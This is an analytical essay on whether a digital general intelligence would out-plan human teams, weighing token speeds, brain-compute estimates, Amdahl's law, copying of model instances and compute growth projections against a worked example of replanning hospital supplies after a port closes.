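# Would a digital general intelligence outpace human planning? Thinking speed, freedom from biological limits and self-improvement

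## The claim, its parts and an example to test it on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that performs at about the level of a typical person on most thinking tasks. Some AI researchers have long argued that such a system would out-plan people even if it were no cleverer than they are. Because it would run on computer chips, it might think faster than a brain, run as many simultaneous copies, go without sleep or food, and improve its own design. Companies, armies and governments that relied on human planners would then be responding to plans that the machine had already revised.

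### Intelligence, planning and pace

Researchers have used the term AGI to mean different things. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". The framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and puts planning under the "executive functions" that serve goal-directed behaviour. Speed is not one of the ten, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, so a system could match people on every faculty and still be slow. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure speed, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

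Another Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence (ASI) as a general system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, the report describes tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) instead compared a superintelligence with the best individual brains, and did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences.

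On this definition, one AGI roughly matches one ordinary person, and a team of twenty specialists is well above it. If the AGI still out-plans the team, the reason must be speed, copies or some other benefit of running on chips. However, Genewein and colleagues add that today's models already exceed people in many respects, so the first AGI would be superhuman on many tasks.

A specialised system, such as a chess engine or a protein-structure predictor, is built or trained for one narrow kind of task. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

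People disagree about whether AGI already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to champion the term, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do on his own, but faster. That speed would matter a good deal to the argument about planning, which rests partly on how fast a machine thinks.

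Planning means choosing a sequence of actions towards a goal and revising it as the world changes. Classical research on automated planning often left out the revising. According to *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), it assumed a static, known world that only the planner's own actions changed. Real planners share the world with other agents with their own goals, so they have to monitor, extend and repair a plan while carrying it out. *SmartPM* (2018), a work on software that adapts processes as they run, describes a "continuous planner" that repeatedly sets goals, plans and acts.

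Outpacing someone in planning means reaching a workable plan, or its next revision, before they do. DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment from 2025, shows why the plan has to be workable. AI tools produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked, and a general said that people would have to keep checking them for the foreseeable future. If a person needs ten minutes to check a plan, having the machine write it in two seconds instead of twenty barely reduces the total time.

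DASH-3 measured both the speed and the quality of plans. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best machine solutions were viable. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. The tools therefore outpaced people on both measures, though the comparison somewhat favors the tools. It sets the best tools against typical human performance, in a simulation where staff added the weather by hand, and the Air Force's own press office published the figures. The tools also did only one kind of job, so the result is weak evidence about general intelligence.

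### Where the argument comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good put forward most of the argument in the 1960s. Good (1962) suggested that machines that communicate with one another could act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow. In a 1965 paragraph reprinted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

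He thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century, but it did not. In a passage from the 1965 paper, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he guessed that computers would pulse about a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", doing much of its work simultaneously.

Engineers now call the two quantities that Good distinguished serial speed and throughput. Serial speed is how fast a chain of steps can finish when each step depends on the last. Throughput is the total work per hour of all the processes running side by side. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and an instance is one running copy of a model. The number of tokens one instance writes per second roughly indicates its serial speed, while the total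 for all instances is the throughput. An operator can raise throughput by buying more chips without making any single answer arrive sooner.

Good's remarks became a systematic list in Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Sotala sorted the possible advantages into four categories:

- hardware advantages, meaning greater serial speed, more parallel processing and more memory;
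- self-improvement advantages, such as better algorithms, new mental modules and a motivation system free of boredom and fatigue;
- co-operative advantages, such as copying, shared goals, clearer communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another;
- human handicaps, meaning the biases and faulty rules of thumb that a digital mind might lack.

He argued that even a small edge in speed adds up, since a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month over a year. But he said the hardware advantages require hardware to keep improving, copying requires enough machines to run the copies, and nearly everything else requires minds that are easy to understand and modify. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it could be slow.

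Sotala also cited Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. If a fraction *f* of a computation can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). When nine tenths of the work can run in parallel, ten processors give a factor of about 5 and a thousand give just under 10, which is the limit however many are added.

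Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a mind could exceed ours, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. The guide illustrates the difference between the first two with an internet search. Someone who searches for a fact at ten times the normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one.

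The book lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. One advantage extends Good's remark about committees. A "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the conflicting aims that slow down any large human group.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since made a stronger form of the argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that physical law permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people. Such minds would never sleep or eat, and they could copy themselves and trade experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions might be decisive, and they cite the Spanish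 conquistadors as people who turned relatively small advantages into dominance. The example is weak evidence about planning in particular, because the conquistadors also had steel, horses, local allies and the diseases they carried. Physical law also sets only an upper bound, so it doesn't show what any actual system would do.

Genewein and colleagues give the most recent list, which has six entries. They expect all six to grow as computers become more powerful. The right-hand column below relates each entry to the claim about planning.

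| Advantage in Genewein and colleagues | What it means | What it could do for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A model can take in several books in seconds | Faster steps |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power speeds up one chain of thought or runs more of them side by side | Faster steps, or more work at once |
| Working memory and memorisation | A system can hold and recall far more than a person | Plans that take more facts into account |
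| Substrate independence | A system can move from one computer to another, perhaps while running | No dependence on one body |
| Lossless replication | Operators can copy a system together with everything it has learned, and pause or restore it | More copies, and backups |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Instances can pass on what they learn, in some cases as raw learning signals | Copies that learn together |

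The table doesn't include any reason for a system to improve itself, or skill at planning as such. Genewein and colleagues also set aside the interfaces through which an AI acts on the world and the legal limits on it, though real plans depend heavily on both. They do note some disadvantages of digital machines, which may use more energy than analogue ones would need and have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep models of the world and of each other because they can communicate so little at a time, and that they use those models to predict and plan. A machine without this bottleneck might never develop such models. Training on human writing seems to supply some of what is missing, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

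### Six premises

The claim that AGI would out-plan people combines six premises: the machine takes each step faster, many copies of it can run at once, it has no bodily limits, it can improve itself, it has a reason to do so, and its generality matters for planning. Any one could be false even if the other five were true.

Faster steps would fail if a capable model took as long as a person to reach each decision, though its owner could still run a thousand instances through the night. Copying could fail if a very fast system filled a whole data centre, leaving no hardware for a second instance. How much that limit matters depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so that doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling the chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly tenfold a year, by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for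 greater investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounding down. Freedom from bodily limits is a separate part of the claim. Chips do not sleep, but they need electricity, cooling and repair, and a planner can run for only eight hours a day if that is all the time its operator can get on a crowded machine.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A system could be fast, tireless and easy to copy for years without finding a better design. Whether its discoveries would speed up or slow down depends largely on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A system able to improve itself might also have no reason to. Some theorists expect the reason to arise as an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because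 it helps achieve another. But the system wouldn't need its own reason if its developers set it to work on AI research.

Generality matters because a chess engine could satisfy the other five premises and still be no help in persuading a customs office to open early. But if a planning job comes down to one well-defined calculation, a specialised system may do it better, and the general system's breadth adds nothing. One common measure of how much an AI can take on is its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it from over a hundred software tasks. A 50% time horizon of six weeks would mean that the system is likely to succeed half the time on jobs that take an expert six weeks. It would not measure how long the machine takes,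 or how well it would deal with hospitals and shipping firms.

The conclusion does not need all six premises. Faster steps might be enough by themselves when a planner works alone and its plans are sound. Even together, the six premises do not guarantee the conclusion, because a planner may spend its time on something that none of them covers.

### Twenty people and a closed port

Suppose a port closes and the twenty people who plan a region's hospital supplies have to start again. The new plan takes them six 40-hour weeks, or 240 working hours. They spend 180 of those hours on desk work, which means counting stocks, comparing suppliers, drawing up routes, and writing and checking drafts. They spend the other 60 waiting for answers from outsiders such as shipping firms, customs officials and the hospitals themselves. If all twenty people are busy throughout the desk work, it amounts to 3,600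 person-hours. These figures are invented for illustration, and they assume for simplicity that desk work and waiting never overlap.

Faster steps would shorten the 180 hours. More copies would spread out the 3,600 person-hours, to the extent that the work can be divided. A planner without bodily limits could also work nights and weekends, which the 240 hours leave out. Self-improvement would help only if a better version arrived before the plan was due. Generality is useful here because the job mixes route calculations with judgements about people, such as whether to believe a supplier who promises delivery by Friday.

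The 60 hours of waiting will shrink only if the outsiders answer sooner or the planner finds a way to ask them less. By Amdahl's law, a machine that did all the desk work instantly would still need those 60 hours, a quarter of the original time, so it could finish the job at most four times as fast. The plan may also have to change. If a supplier drops out in the third week, the human team and the machine both have to revise their plans, and whichever has a workable new version first has outpaced the other.

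## How to compare thinking speed in brains and chips

Comparisons of thinking speed often begin with hardware. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange optical signals at close to the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast.

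Most neurons also take time to pass a signal on, because they do it by releasing chemicals across a small gap, the synapse. The forum essay *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow* puts this delay at 0.5 to 1 millisecond, so a signal would take at least half a second to cross a thousand synapses in a row.

Such delays limit how many steps a brain can take in a row. Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second uses at most about a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. Chips are far better at calculations that require many simple steps in sequence, such as simulating a fleet of trucks minute by minute. But human planners already use ordinary computers for those calculations, so an AGI would have little advantage over the planners there.

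### Why the ratio of ten million misleads

Clock speed and neuron firing rate don't directly measure thinking speed, because a single tick or firing is not a thought. Brains make up for slow neurons by using a huge number of them at once, as Bostrom himself points out. Recognising a face takes a fraction of a second because millions of neurons work on the image together.

Chips need a vast number of operations to produce a single token, which is about three quarters of a word. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model learned in training. A model that uses 100 billion of them would need about 200 billion operations per token. The chip does many of these at the same time, but the model's layers have to run in order, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Even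 at 750 tokens a second, which is very fast for a leading model, a 2-gigahertz processor ticks about 2.7 million times per token, so producing one token uses up most of the factor of ten million.

Moving data often takes longer than arithmetic. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post for the chip company Cerebras, explains that graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, spend much of their time waiting for data because they must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory as they generate a response. Suppose the weights fill 400 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 20,000 gigabytes a second. If every token needs all the weights, one user can get at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the processor's clock is. Serving many users with each pass through the weights raises the total number of tokens generated per second, but not the speed for each user.

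Cerebras tries to avoid this problem by making chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of fast memory, so that the weights stay on the chip. The brain has a similar advantage. A commenter on the forum essay notes that its three-dimensional structure reduces the need to move data over long distances.

### How much computing the brain does

Another way to compare brains and chips is by total computing power, usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is an addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task the brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than thirty experts and considered four methods.

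Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, far below Bostrom's peak of 200 times a second. At those rates, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate assumes that this range also covers learning and that modelling the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would add little to it.

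Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough computing power to match the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. The estimates from his other methods mostly overlap with his main range but don't narrow it. Scaling up from image-recognition networks to the whole brain gives about 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and scaling up from networks that predict retinal signals gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. He describes all of these as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

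The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, get 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second if each firing of a neuron or synapse counts as one operation. Counting every molecule that binds at a synapse raises the figure to about 10¹⁹. Counting only the information in the neurons' pulses lowers it to a few times 10¹².

These estimates suggest how many brain-like programs a given computer could run, and how fast. Suppose a computer delivers 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If a mind needs 10¹⁵, the machine might run a thousand minds at normal speed, or one mind a thousand times faster if the memory can keep up and the steps don't have to wait for one another. If a mind needs 10²¹, the same machine would take almost 17 minutes to run one second of thought. Brain-compute estimates are too uncertain to settle how fast an AGI would think. Measuring what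 people and existing models produce is more informative.

### Words, bits and tokens

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews most of a century of measurements of human performance. It puts an advanced typist at 120 words a minute and comfortable narration at 160. To compare different activities, it converts such figures into bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the advanced typist, who produces two five-letter words a second, works at about 10 bits a second. Reading runs at 28 to 45 bits a second, or about 340 to 540 words a minute by the same conversion.

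Activities that don't involve language give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft also work at about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second, and they use 10 as a round figure for human behaviour. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

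The low figure of 10 bits a second doesn't cover everything the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the measure counts choices that change the outcome, such as which face of the cube to turn next, and ignores the fine control of the fingers that carries them out. Jiang adds that a faster stream of plans might exist inside the brain without showing up in behaviour, and that nobody has measured it. Planning consists largely of choices that the measure counts, so 10 bits a second is at least a reasonable starting point.

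People also seem to make these choices one at a time. Zheng and Meister cite research showing that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves in turn, although examining them all at once would give them a powerful advantage. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't run many thoughts in parallel.

Language models now produce text much faster than people do. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives 68.2 tokens a second as the standard speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and more than 1,000 for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. According to *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's larger GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750 tokens a second in that mode, up to 14 times its standard speed. This implies a standard speed of about 54. The table below converts these rates to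 words, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

| Who or what | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced typist | – | 120 |
| Narrator | – | 160 |
| Reader | – | about 340–540 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | about 2,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | about 3,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to about 34,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 45,000 |

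At top speed, GPT-5.6 Sol generates text about 280 times as fast as a good typist and about 210 times as fast as a narrator speaks. In standard mode, it is only about 15 times as fast as the narrator. These advantages are large, but far smaller than a factor of ten million.

Even these ratios are hard to interpret. The typist is copying a manuscript, and composing new text usually takes longer, so the machine's real lead is larger. But many models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. People do much of that work silently, so counting written words leaves it out. A planner who looks at a map for a minute and says "use the northern road" has produced four words, while a model might need two thousand tokens to reach the same conclusion, which would still take less than three seconds at 750 tokens a second.

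### Whether a narrow channel helps people think

Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep models because they can communicate so little, which gives a reason to doubt that a faster channel is always better. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) defines a system's "embodiment factor" as its computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. For a desktop computer, he uses 10 billion operations a second and a billion bits a second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person, he uses 10¹⁸ operations a second, a rough estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, and 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶. Lawrence (2026) puts human communication at about 2,000 bits a minute and machine communication in the billions.

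Lawrence compares people to racing cars with powerful engines and tyres as narrow as a bicycle's, which need extraordinary control. To show how much people can convey with very little, he describes a man who comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa. Her mother is seriously ill. Neither of them speaks, but he goes to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows.

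Planners rely on the same kind of understanding. If someone on the hospital team says "do what we did in the March strike", a colleague who was there can reconstruct the routes, suppliers and favours involved. Counting the bits in that sentence would greatly underestimate how much it communicated.

Lawrence's argument explains well how people accomplish so much with so few words, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI. His ratio compares two different things, because the computer's billion bits a second are raw data, which might be a film, while the human figure counts only language. GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens a second are about 2,800 bits a second if converted the way Zheng and Meister convert English text, or roughly 280 times the human rate.

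A language model's text output is also a narrow channel compared with the computing behind it. The 100-billion-parameter model described above performs 200 billion operations for each token, and each token carries about four bits. That gives an embodiment factor of around 5 × 10¹⁰, billions of times higher than that of Lawrence's desktop computer. If a narrow channel encourages abstraction, models that have to express their reasoning in words may get some of the same benefit.

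### What a fourteenfold speed-up does to a whole task

OpenAI introduced Ultrafast mode on August 13, 2026, as a limited preview for selected customers. It runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. The mode is a useful test case because it changes the model's speed without changing the model itself.

OpenAI's 14-fold figure applies to generating text, but a task also involves running tools, searching files and waiting for other programs. Er reports that Cerebras tested both modes on GDPval, a set of tasks from paid knowledge work, and found that Ultrafast finished whole tasks 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality. Cerebras, which makes the chips, ran the test itself on July 31 in Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other computer work, with the model set to medium reasoning.

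Amdahl's law shows how the two figures can fit together. If writing became 14 times faster and the whole task 5.6 times faster, generating tokens must have taken about 88.5% of the original time. For a 100-minute task, that means about 88.5 minutes of writing and 11.5 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cuts the writing to a little over 6 minutes but doesn't shorten the rest, so the task takes about 18 minutes. Even if writing took no time, the task would still take about 11.5 minutes, so faster writing alone could make it at most about 8.7 times faster.

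The ceiling is sensitive to the inputs. Fourteen is the maximum speedup OpenAI gives, and the average during the test may have been lower. If tokens came 10 times faster, the same 5.6-fold result would mean writing took 91% of the time, and the ceiling would rise to about 11.5. The calculation also assumes the model wrote equally long answers in both modes. But in every case the whole task speeds up by much less than the writing, and each further increase in token speed helps less than the one before.

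Cerebras also timed GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Sol finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Sol was seven times as fast overall, although by Er's figures it generates tokens 11 times as fast.

Tool use and other delays might explain the gap between 7 and 11, but so might the length of the answers. If both models spent all their time writing, Sol would have needed to write about 57% more text than Fable 5 to produce these times. The two also ran in different software, Sol in Codex and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. If either system worked on several questions at once, the totals also reflect throughput. The test is good evidence of how soon a customer would have had the answers, but it can't separate the speed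 of the chips from the behavior of the models.

OpenAI has since released an Ultrafast mode for its newer GPT-6 Astra, which was available by October 1, 2026. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, writes that it generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as Astra's standard mode, using Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Large gains therefore don't require Cerebras's unusual chips. Harris doesn't give the number of tokens per second, so it isn't clear whether Astra's version is faster than Sol's. Astra's could be faster even with a multiple of 8 rather than Sol's 14, if its standard mode is sufficiently faster than Sol's.

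The choice of baseline can greatly change how fast a single model seems. *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter article on the plan to offer Sol at 750 tokens a second, compares that speed with the fast modes customers could already buy. It is about seven times as fast as Codex's fast mode and five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8's, but 14 times as fast as Sol's own standard mode.

### Common errors

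Several mistakes recur in arguments about machine speed:

- Some people treat clock rate as a measure of thought. Dividing the hospital team's 180 hours of desk work by ten million gives 0.065 seconds. In that time, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode could write about 36 words.
- Tokens are easily mistaken for progress. A model that writes twice as fast but needs twice as many tokens to reach a decision hasn't gained anything. Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, so a thousand tokens from one may hold more words than a thousand from another. The time to a finished, acceptable plan is a better measure.
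- Speed does not guarantee quality. In Cerebras's test, Ultrafast delivered work of the same standard sooner, so a plan with a bad assumption about customs clearance would simply have arrived earlier. Speed can buy quality if the model uses the time it saves to reason for longer or compare more alternatives. Genewein and colleagues count this as a major advantage even if each extra round of thinking helps less than the last. It works only if the model, or someone else, can tell which alternative is best.
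- It is also tempting to read a speed-up between two versions of a model as a lead over people. Ultrafast's 14-fold and 5.6-fold gains compare GPT-5.6 Sol with itself. They don't reveal how long a human expert would need for the same tasks.

### The port plan with faster desk work

In the example of the closed port, twenty people spend 180 hours on desk work and 60 hours waiting for answers from outsiders. If an AGI did the desk work ten times as fast, that part would take 18 hours. The waiting would still take 60, so the plan would be ready after 78 hours instead of 240, about 3.1 times as fast.

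| Speed-up of desk work | Desk work (hours) | Waiting (hours) | Total (hours) | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 60 | 240 | 1 |
| 2 times | 90 | 60 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 18 | 60 | 78 | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 1.8 | 60 | 61.8 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 60 | 60 | 4 |

Going from twice as fast to ten times as fast saves 72 hours. A further tenfold improvement saves only about 16 hours, and any speedup beyond that saves less than two. A developer would soon help this team more by reducing the waiting time than by speeding up the model.

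The factor of ten is an assumption, and it might be hard for a single instance to reach. The team's desk work takes 3,600 person-hours, so one instance would have to work 200 times as fast as one person to finish it in 18 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 280 times as fast as a good typist, but planners spend only part of their day typing. They also look up stock levels and run routing software, and a model has to wait for the same databases and programs. Several instances could share the work.

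Changes to the plan may speed up more than the plan as a whole. If a supplier drops out in the third week, the team might need nine hours to rework the routes and one hour to get an answer from a replacement. If desk work were ten times faster, the revision would take 1.9 hours instead of ten, making it about 5.3 times faster. If the planners already had a second supplier under contract and didn't need to ask anyone, the revision would be ten times faster.

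## How to count the gain from running many copies

An operator who needs more planning done can start another instance of a trained model whenever a computer is available, while training another hospital planner takes years. How much the extra instances help depends on how many the hardware can run and how well they divide the work.

### Why a model can be copied and a person cannot

A language model's weights hold everything it learned in training, so copying the weights file to another suitable computer copies the model. What an instance learns during a job is also stored as data: the text it has read and written, its saved notes and the intermediate results in the chip's memory. An operator could save all of this on the third day of a planning job and start fifty instances from that point, each with the same information about the suppliers as the original. Genewein and colleagues add that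 an operator could train one instance as a specialist, start many copies when demand rises, and halt them later without losing anything.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton contrasts digital computers with brains. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware. This uses a lot of energy and requires precise manufacturing, but it lets the same model run on physically different machines. Hardware that works more like a brain would save energy by exploiting the quirks of its own components, but what it learned would be useless on any other device. Hinton calls such computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger device could acquire that knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, which he describes as slow and painful. A retiring planner has the same difficulty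 passing on what she learned from thirty years of dealing with customs officials.

### From chips to instances

The number of instances is the available computing power divided by the computing power one instance uses. Multiplying that number by each instance's tokens per second gives the workforce's total throughput.

The leading companies keep the size of their models secret, so the clearest example is an older one. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and published unusually full details. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. Suppose Meta used all those chips to run the model instead:

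1. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 810 billion operations.
2. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second therefore uses about 40 trillion operations a second.
3. The 16,000 chips together deliver about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
4. Dividing the third figure by the second gives about 160,000 instances.
5. At 50 tokens a second each, they would write about 8 million tokens a second.

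This is close to the best case, because chips that generate text often spend more time waiting for data than chips in training do. If each chip performed only 100 trillion useful operations a second, there would be about 40,000 instances writing a total of 2 million tokens a second.

Memory can lower the count further. Many instances can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own memory for what it has read, about half a megabyte per token for this model. An instance working with 100,000 tokens of stock lists and contracts would need about 50 gigabytes. If every group of eight chips held one copy of the weights at one byte per parameter, the remaining memory would hold only about 9,000 such instances.

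The same model on the same chips could thus run as between 9,000 and 160,000 instances. Even 9,000 would write 450,000 tokens a second, as many words as about 125,000 people talking without a pause. This word count doesn't measure how many good planners the instances would replace.

Companies already run swarms of this size. In September 2026, OpenAI set 10,000 agents (instances that each carry out a task on their own, usually with tools such as a web browser or code editor) to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. It had an answer 88 hours later, as Virani (2026) recounts in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*. One agent would need a century to do those 880,000 hours of work. Virani notes a continuing debate about how far the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others had guided OpenAI to its starting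 point.

### How copies pool what they learn

Hinton argues that identical copies can also share what they learn very efficiently. During training, a program works out how to nudge each weight so that the model makes smaller errors. Suppose it does this for a thousand identical copies, each with a different batch of text. For one weight, it may calculate an increase of 0.003 from one copy's batch and a decrease of 0.001 from another's. The program averages the thousand nudges for each weight and applies the result to every copy. The copies stay identical, and each has learned from all the batches. According to Hinton, this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

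Averaging works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. No two brains match connection by connection, so people have to put what they know into words to share it.

Most planners that run on today's models could not use this method while they work. As Genewein and colleagues describe, the usual training process ends with fixed weights, and researchers are still trying to build models that keep learning in use. If an instance discovers in the third week that a customs office ignores email on Fridays, it records this in its notes, and its weights stay the same. The developer can collect such notes from thousands of instances and train the next version on them, but that version may arrive long after the plan is due.

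Pooled records also have gaps. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. A log might record that one instance phoned a supplier and got a good price, but not why it decided to phone.

Until models can learn on the job, copies have to share their discoveries much as people do, by writing them down. But they can quickly read everything the other copies write.

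### The ten-billion-fold projection

The number of instances should rise quickly as chips and algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues project that if the trends of the past decade continue for another ten years, effective compute will grow by a factor of ten billion. An operator could then run ten billion instances for each one it can run today, more than there are people on Earth.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
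|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.5 | about 58 |
| More investment | 2.5 | about 9,500 |
| Better algorithms | 3 | about 59,000 |
| All three, rounded down | 10 | 10 billion |
| Hardware and algorithms only, rounded down | 4 | about 1 million |

Investment is the least secure of the three. To sustain this growth, a company that spends $10 billion on computers this year would have to spend about $95 trillion in the tenth year, which is most of what the world economy now produces in a year. Growth in spending will almost certainly slow well before then.

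Even if spending stopped growing, the same budget would run about a million times as many instances of today's models after ten years. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a job that costs $1 billion in computing today. It would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

Both projections count copies of a model that stays the same, but better models may need much more computing power per instance, and companies may spend much of the new capacity on research. Small errors in the assumed growth rates also compound. If algorithms improved twofold a year instead of threefold, the no-investment figure would fall from about a million to about 59,000. The projection gives a reasonable idea of how cheap today's abilities could become, but it is a poor guide to how many AGIs will be running in 2036.

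### What nine copies of Claude achieved

A large workforce is valuable only if its members add to one another's work. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment with nine agents, all running its model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for the problem people would face in supervising machines smarter than themselves.

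The researchers scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the strong model does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 hours of work, or about 89 hours per agent. The work cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

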